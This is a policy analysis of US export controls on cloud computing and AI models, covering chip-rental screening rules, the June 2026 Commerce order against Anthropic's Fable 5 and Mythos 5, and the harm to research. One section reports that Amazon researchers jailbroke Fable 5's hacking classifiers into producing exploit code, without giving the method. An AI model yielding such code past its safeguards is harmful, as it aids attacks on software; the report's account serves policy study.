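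*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers. They would secure the models and data on their machines, keep records, verify what customers tell the government, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators. The paper argues that providers can do much of this without reading customers' data.

The narrower scheme addresses most of the privacy objection and removes much of the cost, but it does less to prevent deception. A shell company's forged papers are equally convincing at any threshold, though a provider with 20 large customers can examine each of them more closely than one with two million small customers. The scheme also depends on the provider wanting to comply, and investigators doubted that Megaspeed did.

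### Customer screening in the January 2026 chip rule

BIS first put customer screening into force in January 2026, on a small scale. An exporter that wants case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China or Macau must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures. Those procedures have to keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on BIS's lists, including any that would log in remotely. Ordinary Chinese companies may rent the chips if the exporter lists them as remote users.

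| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1977 emergency-powers statute | 2018 Act |
| Who checks customers | American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | The buyer in China or Macau |
| Who must stay out | Nobody, unless Commerce adds a restriction | Military, weapons and listed users |
| What the government learns | Foreign customers training large models | The buyer's procedures and a list of remote users |
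| Status | Never final | In force |

The terms have obvious weaknesses. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures but does not say which documents a buyer must ask for or how it should trace owners. The American exporter must vouch for a data center in China that it does not run. BIS says it will routinely verify exporters' certifications, but its agents can visit a Chinese site only with Beijing's cooperation. The list of users also describes the buyer's plans when the exporter applies, but cloud customers change over time.

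BIS placed further limits on the models that customers train. If the buyer rents out the machines, neither it nor its customers may transfer a model's weights to anyone not named in the license application without BIS's approval. Read literally, this rule stops a customer from publishing an open model, as Chinese developers often do, because publication gives the weights to everyone. BIS could easily notice a published model, but it would have great difficulty proving which chips had trained it, and it could not detect a private copy on a hard drive.

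### Does a rule have to catch small customers?

Pessimists can use these problems to make a strong argument that the limits would fail. Chinese companies can hide behind shell companies, split their orders and move to foreign providers, while BIS has a few hundred people to stop them. Honest companies would bear the cost of the checks, and the companies the government wants to restrict would still get their computing.

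Supporters of limits usually reply that a rule doesn't have to catch everyone. A student with eight chips or a start-up with 100 cannot train a model that competes with the best. Training one takes thousands of chips in one place, a building to hold them, tens of megawatts of power and usually a large loan. Even journalists, who have no subpoena power, found ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, Tencent's chips in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia.

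Events since November give the reply some support. Moonshot expects its releases to slow down, and data centers in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Both suggest that Chinese companies can't easily rent the same chips under another name. But it is early, and companies that have found a way around the rule have no reason to announce it.

The Megaspeed case shows a gap in the reply, because BIS can easily find a large cluster without learning who is using it. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, its imports appeared in customs data, and its main site used as much power as a small city. Everyone involved could see the cluster, but investigators still needed years to work out who was behind it and where the chips had gone.

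That makes enforcement against large users manageable. Only a limited number of data centers in the world can provide tens of thousands of advanced chips, and BIS could investigate the main customers of each one even with a modest staff, if operators had to identify them. BIS would miss many rentals of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, including some large enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. A rule enforced this way would therefore slow Chinese developers without shutting them out.

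## What happened when Commerce barred foreign nationals from two AI models?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce required a license before any foreign national could use two new models from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its legal authority to do so is doubtful.

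### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

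After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the company received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. He required a license for any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would cover a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Paris. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

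Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but this doesn't distinguish a Canadian in Boston from an American there. Even checking passports would not be enough, because a Canadian with US permanent residency is not a foreign person under the EAR. Many people also reach the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for any internal tool or automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

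After daily talks with Anthropic, Lutnick relaxed the requirement in two steps. On June 26 he let the company give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to listed organizations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

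On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on releasing future ones. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

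### The government's reason

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller public account, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's reply that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Beijing company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit code. If so, keeping Fable 5 from China because of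 this jailbreak achieved little. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and officials may have worried that a better jailbreak would unlock the abilities of Mythos 5.

The disagreement was partly about what should justify a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and restricting it because it has any dangerous ability. Anthropic argued on the first basis. The second would cover nearly every leading model, but it is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what all the rival models can do. It also lets them act before a dangerous ability spreads irreversibly. Commerce did not say which basis it had used.

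Before the jailbreak, officials had also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. They considered export controls after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to the model, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

Some observers suspected the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But on June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

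### A letter in place of a rule

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it and takes effect on receipt. BIS does not have to publish the letter or treat competitors alike. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia received one in 2025 about sales to China. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it applied to foreign persons of every nationality.

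Using a letter mainly spared BIS from defining what it was controlling. In a public rule, BIS would have had to describe the models covered, and OpenAI and Google could have checked whether theirs were among them. Rozenshtein observes that a letter avoids the delay of taking public comments, but a published rule could have avoided it too, since Congress exempted most export controls from the comment requirement.

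Lutnick cited two legal bases: section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which covers emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines both. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, or of diversion to their military-intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (2025) lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with two country groups that include Iran and Cuba.

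Canada and Britain are not on that list, so section 744.22 is an awkward basis for a worldwide requirement. Commerce could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, but that is true of almost any online service. Applications under the section also face a presumption of denial, so one for a Canadian programmer would probably have failed.

Section 1758 has no such list of countries, but it requires several departments to first identify a technology through a process that includes public comment. In a June 18 letter, published as Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process.

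Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing on July 14 that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that for is-informed letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses. That answer may be enough for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce met the requirements of section 1758.

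Kessler also said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This finding makes the ban harder to understand, though the center may have reached it only after June 12.

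When asked whether the government would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating such models, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). For now, a presidential order of June 2 has set up a voluntary system for companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if companies do not follow it, so the system is not fully voluntary.

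### Does a model's reply export anything?

Commerce can require a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer. Rozenshtein considers three things that Anthropic might have been exporting: the model's weights, access to the running model, and its replies.

The weights are the easiest case. Sending them abroad would probably be an export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have restricted some of Anthropic's researchers but not its customers.

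The argument that access is an export depends on distillation. A Chinese laboratory could acquire much of Fable 5's ability by training its own model on Fable 5's answers, without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) presents the government's more general case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier models.

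BIS's own record is the main counterargument. Its three advisory opinions treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS also said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential" access to technology is not a release. The essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code. Engineers can do that with enough effort, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The distillation argument is also much stronger for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts than for a lawyer who sends twelve, so it supports a limit on volume better than a ban on every foreign user.

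The government's case is strongest for the models' replies. If a user in Beijing asked a model for information required to produce a controlled item and received it, technology would have crossed the border, much as if an engineer in Texas had emailed it. In 2009 BIS treated the results that customers download differently from a provider's own technical advice. A model's reply resembles both, because the customer starts the computation but the useful knowledge comes from the provider's model.

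Most of the models' replies, such as a summary of a contract, contain no controlled technology. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their replies might help someone build. If only some replies are exports, Commerce could require Anthropic to block those, which Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do. Barring every foreign user would make sense only if the classifiers did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

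The courts may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, a California company that used Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their replies are exempt "informational materials". A Harvard Law Review essay describes that exemption as limiting the 1977 emergency-powers statute but not the EAR. But the 2018 Act bars Commerce from regulating material that the 1977 statute exempts, so Legion's argument may be stronger than the essay suggests. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to block.

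### Who lost access

The evidence of harm comes from statements and news reports, not measurements. Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to a model they had been using to build the company's software. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint called the harm "existential." That is probably an exaggeration, since the model had been public for three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

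Researchers lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when Anthropic shut them off. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and researchers objected that the ban was hampering their work defending software. Rozenshtein warned that a control could also keep Anthropic's foreign staff from the models they needed to repair. Anthropic still trained a new classifier within the 18 days, and it reports that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so programmers still faced some disruption after the models returned.

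Allied governments objected mainly to their dependence on Washington. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The June 26 letter then restored access for American institutions first, and European officials did not know when theirs would be restored. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare for another such order.

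### Comparison with chip controls

The shutdown is good evidence that a broad, sudden control can cut off people the government does not want to restrict. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for giving even one foreign person access and no penalty for shutting out millions of Americans, so it chose the safe course. A cloud provider that rents chips to many small customers would have the same incentive under a similar order.

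The chip control that BIS adopted in November is quite different, however.

| | June 2026 letter | Section 744.24 (November 2026 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Giving foreign persons access to two models | Supplying chips to certain foreign data centers |
| What providers must check | Each user's nationality | Where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Minimum size | None | More than 757 H100s |
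| Time to comply | 90 minutes | 90 days for existing services |
| Foreign users of machines in the US | Covered | Not covered |

A data center operator has few customers that rent more than 757 H100s, and it can ask each about its ownership before signing a contract. The June shutdown is therefore weak evidence of whether the November rule will cut off ordinary users.

It may also understate the harm from losing chips. Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model the same evening, while a laboratory that lost a cluster might have to wait months for another or pay much more.

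Without new legislation, Commerce would find it harder to call chip rental an export than to call model access one, because a model's reply can contain technical knowledge that the customer did not have, while a rented chip only processes the customer's own data and code. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS write a control on rented chips as broad as the June letter.

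## How could broad cloud controls harm research in the United States?

A broad control on cloud access could keep foreign researchers off the computers they use, burden universities and small companies with checks and licenses, reduce technology companies' revenue, and discourage lawful work with foreigners. "Broad" here means that the control covers foreign persons of every nationality and has no minimum amount of computing, which the House version of the Remote Access Security Act would permit. The United States has never had such a control, apart from the 18 days in June 2026 when Commerce barred foreign nationals from two AI models, so most claims about harm to research are predictions. The measured harm comes from older controls, under which American companies lost sales and gave up business that the rules still allowed.

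### Foreign researchers in American AI

Most graduate students in computing at American universities are foreign. In fall 2024, 96,536 of the 161,368 graduate students in computer and information sciences (60%) held temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Graduate students in science, engineering, and health broad fields*. The share was 62% among doctoral students in those sciences and 69% among doctoral students in electrical and computer engineering, the field that trains chip designers.

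Temporary visa holders are the closest available proxy for foreign persons, because the EAR's definition excludes citizens and permanent residents. They earned 58% of the computing doctorates awarded in 2024, while citizens and permanent residents earned 37%, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). The share in AI seems to be about the same. International students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade (National Security Policy Center, 2026).

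The share of foreign persons among working AI researchers is harder to establish. The Association of American Universities (AAU) cites a National Science Board figure that 57% of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. But the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts people as foreign-born regardless of citizenship. Many of them have become citizens or permanent residents, so an export control would not affect them.

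*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By the 2025 meeting, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, according to The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*. A first degree doesn't establish current citizenship, but these figures suggest how much American AI depends on people who arrive as foreign persons.

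These researchers tend to stay. Among computing graduates on temporary visas who finished doctorates in 2024 and had definite plans, 90% were staying in the country (ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026)). Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions were still at one six years later. If a control made the United States a worse place to do AI research, the country could therefore lose decades of a person's work.

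That loss is a prediction, and it would be hard to measure. If BIS imposed a broad control, it would be difficult to separate its effect from a decline in arrivals that has already begun for unrelated reasons. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though arrivals still exceed departures. International graduate enrollment was also down 12% one recent autumn, which colleges blamed on visa problems and travel restrictions, according to PBS's *Foreign enrollment at U.S. colleges holds steady despite Trump's visa crackdown*.

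### The fundamental research exclusion

The EAR already protect most university research through the fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8. It exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, without restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons (JD Supra's *Opportunity to Comment on Emerging Technologies*). The policy behind the exclusion dates from a 1985 presidential directive, which said that such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible.

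The exclusion covers information, not equipment such as an H100. When the Chinese student in Boston trains a model on her university's cluster and writes a paper about it, she needs no license for the paper because the exclusion covers it, and none for the training because using a machine is not an export. If Congress and BIS made remote use of a chip a controlled transaction, she might need a license for the training even though the paper stayed exempt.

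BIS's 2018 promise not to extend its authority to fundamental research would not help her either, because the cluster's chips are subject to the EAR however they are used. The House bill has no exception for research or for people inside the United States.

A license could also weaken the exclusion. In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five university associations wrote that they understood the exclusion to apply only if nobody had restricted publication or participation in the research. Suppose BIS licensed a cluster on condition that Chinese students stayed off it. On the associations' reading, that condition might remove the protection from everyone's work on the cluster, and the university would have to check whether unpublished results were controlled technology. The regulation puts more weight on the freedom to publish,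 so the risk is uncertain, but a cautious compliance office might act on it anyway.

### What universities and companies told BIS in 2018

The responses to BIS's 2018 notice on emerging technologies are the best record of what American researchers fear from broad controls. BIS received more than 200 replies (Schwarber, 2019, *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*). Most warned that broad controls could hamper innovation (ASME, *Department of Commerce’s Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation*).

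The five university associations, which represent all the major American research universities and medical schools, welcomed the promise on fundamental research. They asked BIS not to control a technology unilaterally if doing so would harm American research on it. They also wanted BIS to exclude "use" technology for products already in production, meaning information about operating, installing and repairing them. Otherwise a laboratory might need a license to teach a foreign student how to run its equipment. When BIS later turned to "foundational" technologies, the associations again asked for controls that were, in AAU's summary of their letter, "the minimum necessary".

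Companies were more worried about hiring. The Internet Association, whose members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asked BIS not to apply new controls to companies' own foreign employees. It argued that a license requirement is often effectively a ban, because many small companies cannot handle an application and companies cannot delay decisions about hiring or joint research while they wait for a license. Schwarber quotes the National Venture Capital Association's warning of "a tremendous burden for small, high-growth startups" that recruit abroad. Physics and optics societies said that so few people have the skills needed for quantum computing that losing any of them could set a project back.

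Some replies directly addressed AI and cloud computing. R Street's *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce* described American cloud platforms and free AI software as an advantage that the government should be very cautious about endangering. The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to exclude AI and machine learning from export controls altogether. IBM supported new controls on a "narrow list" of technologies but objected to categories that contained widely available products.

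Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, written for the research center CSET, predicted that vague rules on AI software would lead conscientious researchers to share less than the law allowed, while "the brazen" would exploit the ambiguity. He also expected fewer leading researchers to come to the United States and some to leave, and argued that companies would cut research funding if they lost export profits.

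BIS never adopted the broad AI controls that these groups feared, so their predictions remain untested. The groups also had an interest in the outcome, and the letters from universities and internet companies contain little quantitative evidence. Their arguments about foreign staff and slow licenses still apply to a cloud control, perhaps more strongly, because nearly every AI researcher uses advanced chips, while a control on a particular technology mainly affects the people who work on it.

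### Checks, licenses and delay

How much a control would disrupt universities depends partly on where their researchers get computing. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Only about a tenth had access to H100s, and most had no cloud budget and relied on their institutions' own machines. The sample is small and international, so it gives only a rough idea of American practice. American researchers can also apply for free time on shared supercomputers through the National Science Foundation. Since January 2024 they have also been able to apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, which adds computing donated by companies.

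A control on commercial clouds alone would miss much of academic AI research. However, the House bill would also cover a foreign student who logs in to the campus cluster from her desk, and almost every foreign user of a shared supercomputer. The bill's effect on a university would depend less on how much of its research uses rented machines than on how much uses machines that researchers access remotely.

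Licensing each user would be impractical. BIS handled roughly 40,000 license applications a year in the early 2020s, for all kinds of dual-use items. If half of the 96,536 visa-holding graduate students in computing needed one license each, BIS's workload would more than double. BIS would surely accept a single application from each university, or write an exception, to avoid that. But until it did, universities would have to choose between breaking the law and denying students access.

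Short delays would also matter. A foreign student who waited 30 days for a license, the limit the 2018 Act recommends, would lose more than a third of a 12-week summer placement. A doctoral student might miss a conference deadline and have to wait months for the next one.

Know-your-customer checks would be less disruptive than licenses, but they would favor large providers. Amazon can spread the cost of an identity-checking system over millions of customers. A small company renting out a few hundred chips would need many of the same procedures for far fewer customers, and might refuse foreigners instead. No data show how many companies would do so. The June 2026 shutdown suggests the risk is real, though a cloud provider would probably have longer to comply than Anthropic did.

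### Lost sales and research spending

Companies pay for most American AI research, so a control that reduces their income could reduce their research too. The best evidence on income comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It compares American suppliers that had a Chinese customer put on a restricted list by BIS, such as the Entity List, with exporters to China of similar size, in the same industry, whose customers BIS had not listed. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after it. The data on company accounts cover 655 firms between 2007 and 2022, including 126 affected suppliers.

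| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 trading days | −2.5% |
| Market value, average supplier | −$857 million |
| Market value, all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample | −$130 billion |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

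The comparison with similar exporters makes it unlikely that a general slump in trade with China explains these results. The two groups had also been losing and gaining Chinese customers at similar rates before the listings. Crosignani and colleagues calculated the $130 billion figure by multiplying the average loss by the number of suppliers. It reflects investors' expectations more than money the companies had already lost, so the falls in revenue and employment are better evidence of actual damage.

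The study did not measure research and development. Companies that lose revenue may cut research, as Matheny predicted, or they may protect it and cut other jobs. The steady capital spending suggests that these suppliers still saw good long-term opportunities. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also reports that affected companies were not finding new buyers, but it relies on the same study, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

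Nvidia, an obvious test case for AI chips, did not spend as Matheny predicted. Its research and development budget rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, although the chip controls had taken away part of its Chinese market. Demand from American companies grew fast enough to outweigh the lost sales. Nvidia clearly was not short of money for research, though it might have spent even more without the controls.

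Cloud providers would probably lose less than the suppliers in the study did. If ByteDance rents about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from them, as the Center for Technology and Statecraft expects, then at Liquid Compute's late-November price of $7.19 an hour those chips would bring in:

60,000 × 8,760 hours × $7.19 ≈ $3.8 billion a year

The real figure is probably lower, because large customers negotiate discounts and ByteDance may rent far fewer chips. The providers could also rent the machines to other customers. A control on all foreign persons poses a bigger risk because it would affect customers in allied countries, who are worth much more to American cloud providers than China is. If European companies came to expect sudden cutoffs, some would move to European providers.

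Supporters of controls object to judging them by lost sales. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, part of a debate with Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's coauthors, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. A lost sale does little lasting damage if the control stops a Chinese competitor from catching up, but it does a lot if a foreign company makes the sale instead.

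Crosignani and colleagues found some of that substitution. Listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and companies outside the United States that were already selling to them earned more. A cloud control that only the United States enforced might have the same effect wherever customers had another source of chips, though they mostly have no other source for the most advanced ones.

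### Lawful work that people avoid

Companies often give up more business than export controls require. After BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers. They also started 60% to 68% fewer relationships with Chinese customers. This is probably because an unlisted firm might pass goods on to a listed one, or because BIS might list it next. This observed harm supports Matheny's prediction about conscientious researchers, although it concerns companies' sales rather than their science.

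Comparable evidence comes from a different set of security measures. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers suspected of hiding ties to China. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when influential papers were given more weight. Most of these scientists were never investigated. The study suggests that suspicion can reduce lawful research, but biomedical disclosure rules are quite different from a license to use a computer.

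Evidence from AI is weaker. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They also describe a series of prosecutions, many of which later collapsed, that frightened Chinese researchers. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew more than 100 graduate offers after questions from lawmakers. The Economist also found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Recent returnees mentioned good jobs, interesting work and family, so American security policy is at most a partial explanation.

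Open collaboration also creates a security risk. Ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced had gone to work in China, and those ten tended to be unusually influential. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI in 2023. A control on using American chips would not have stopped him from taking home what he had learned, but it might have pushed some of the 87 who stayed to leave as well.

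### Encryption and satellites in the 1990s

Critics of broad controls often cite two episodes from the 1990s in which American rules aimed at foreign customers did damage at home.

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could generally export only programs with short keys, usually 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days by trying keys on ordinary workstations. The rules also restricted research. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued the government over the requirement.

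BIS mostly relaxed the rules in 2000, but the damage continued. Programmers had built the weak export keys into software used all over the internet, and many systems kept accepting them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers and websites, including American ones, use those keys.

The encryption case shows that a control on foreigners can weaken products that Americans use and interfere with academic work. It is a poor guide to whether a chip control would fail. Anyone could copy an encryption program at no cost, unlike an H100, and programmers outside the United States wrote their own. Bernstein's case also concerned permission to publish, and the fundamental research exclusion would still protect publication under a cloud control.

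The satellite controls followed a scandal in which two American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Congress moved commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list in 1999, so even sales to allies needed a munitions license. A European manufacturer began selling satellites that contained no controlled American parts and could therefore be launched on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share over the following decade, and Congress let the president reverse the policy in 2013. The Internet Association cited this episode in its letter to BIS as proof that one country's controls on widely available goods can undercut its technological lead.

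The export rules on American satellites are an inconclusive precedent for cloud controls. A telecommunications slump in the early 2000s also hurt satellite makers, and estimates of how much market share the rules cost them vary widely. European companies could already build good satellites, whereas most foreign clouds depend on Nvidia. The comparison is closer if the controls cover customers in allied countries, since a German company that could not rely on American clouds would have good reason to pay for a European one.

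The munitions rules also applied to universities that built research satellites. The State Department wrote an exemption for them in 2002, three years after the change, but it was largely limited to people from allied countries and did little for Chinese students.

### Would thresholds and exemptions protect researchers?

Supporters of cloud controls reply that academic computing is too small to be affected. In 2024, Princeton bought 300 H100s for AI research and the University of Texas at Austin announced a center with 600. These clusters were large by university standards, but both are below the November 2026 rule's limit of 757 H100s. Most laboratories have only a handful of chips. A broad control with a similar threshold would leave nearly all academic work alone.

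Some shared machines are much larger. Horizon, a national supercomputer for academic research in Texas, was planned with about 4,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. If BIS counted the chips in the whole machine, every foreign user would exceed the limit, even one running a small experiment for an afternoon, but almost none would if it counted only what each person used. The reply is therefore strong when a control sets a sensible threshold for each user, but the House bill has no threshold.

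BIS could also write exemptions, and the Internet Association itself suggested license exceptions combined with reporting. The government can act quickly. In June 2026, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from part of its ban after two weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes wording in the letter that expressly covered deemed exports. But that exemption applied to one company and a list of chosen institutions, and the three-year wait over research satellites suggests that universities should not count on such speed.

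### Would chips not rented to China help American researchers?

A more ambitious reply is that controls would help American research by leaving more computing for Americans. BIS took this idea seriously in January 2026, when it required exporters of H200-class chips to China to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. The condition makes sense only if officials think chips are scarce enough that Chinese and American buyers compete for them.

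Market prices support that view. In late November, renting a B300 for an hour still cost 58% more than a year earlier, even though data centers in Asia had begun offering Americans the capacity they had planned for Chinese clients.

Cutting off Chinese firms could free only a fairly small amount of computing power. Based on the two main estimates of how much these firms rent, a complete cutoff would free 7% to 11% of the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents that King thinks are available to rent worldwide. The gain would shrink over time because some data centers would cancel expansions planned for Chinese customers.

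Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers that lost Chinese customers did not gain American ones in the next three years, which is some evidence against the idea that American demand would make up for lost Chinese sales. However, their data end before most of the AI boom, and many of the suppliers made ordinary electronics and machinery. A company with spare Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 should find buyers much more easily.

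Those buyers would mostly be AI companies, which can outbid a university. Even if the November rule caused all of the recent 7% fall in B300 rental prices, a laboratory renting eight B300s for 30 days would save only about $3,000 on a bill of roughly $44,000. Most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no money to rent chips. A slightly lower price would change little for them, but a license requirement on their university's cluster could stop their work.

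## Which controls would restrict rivals and spare domestic research?

A license requirement could restrict large Chinese developers and spare nearly all American researchers if it applied only above a high computing threshold and only to companies with a headquarters or parent company in a restricted country. The November 2026 rule has both limits but does not cover chips inside the United States. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would cover those chips but has neither limit. Officials could also control cloud access by purpose or type of service, or just require providers to report on their customers.

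### Four users under four sets of rules

The differences are easiest to see with particular users:

- A Chinese doctoral student in Boston logs in to a cluster in Virginia.
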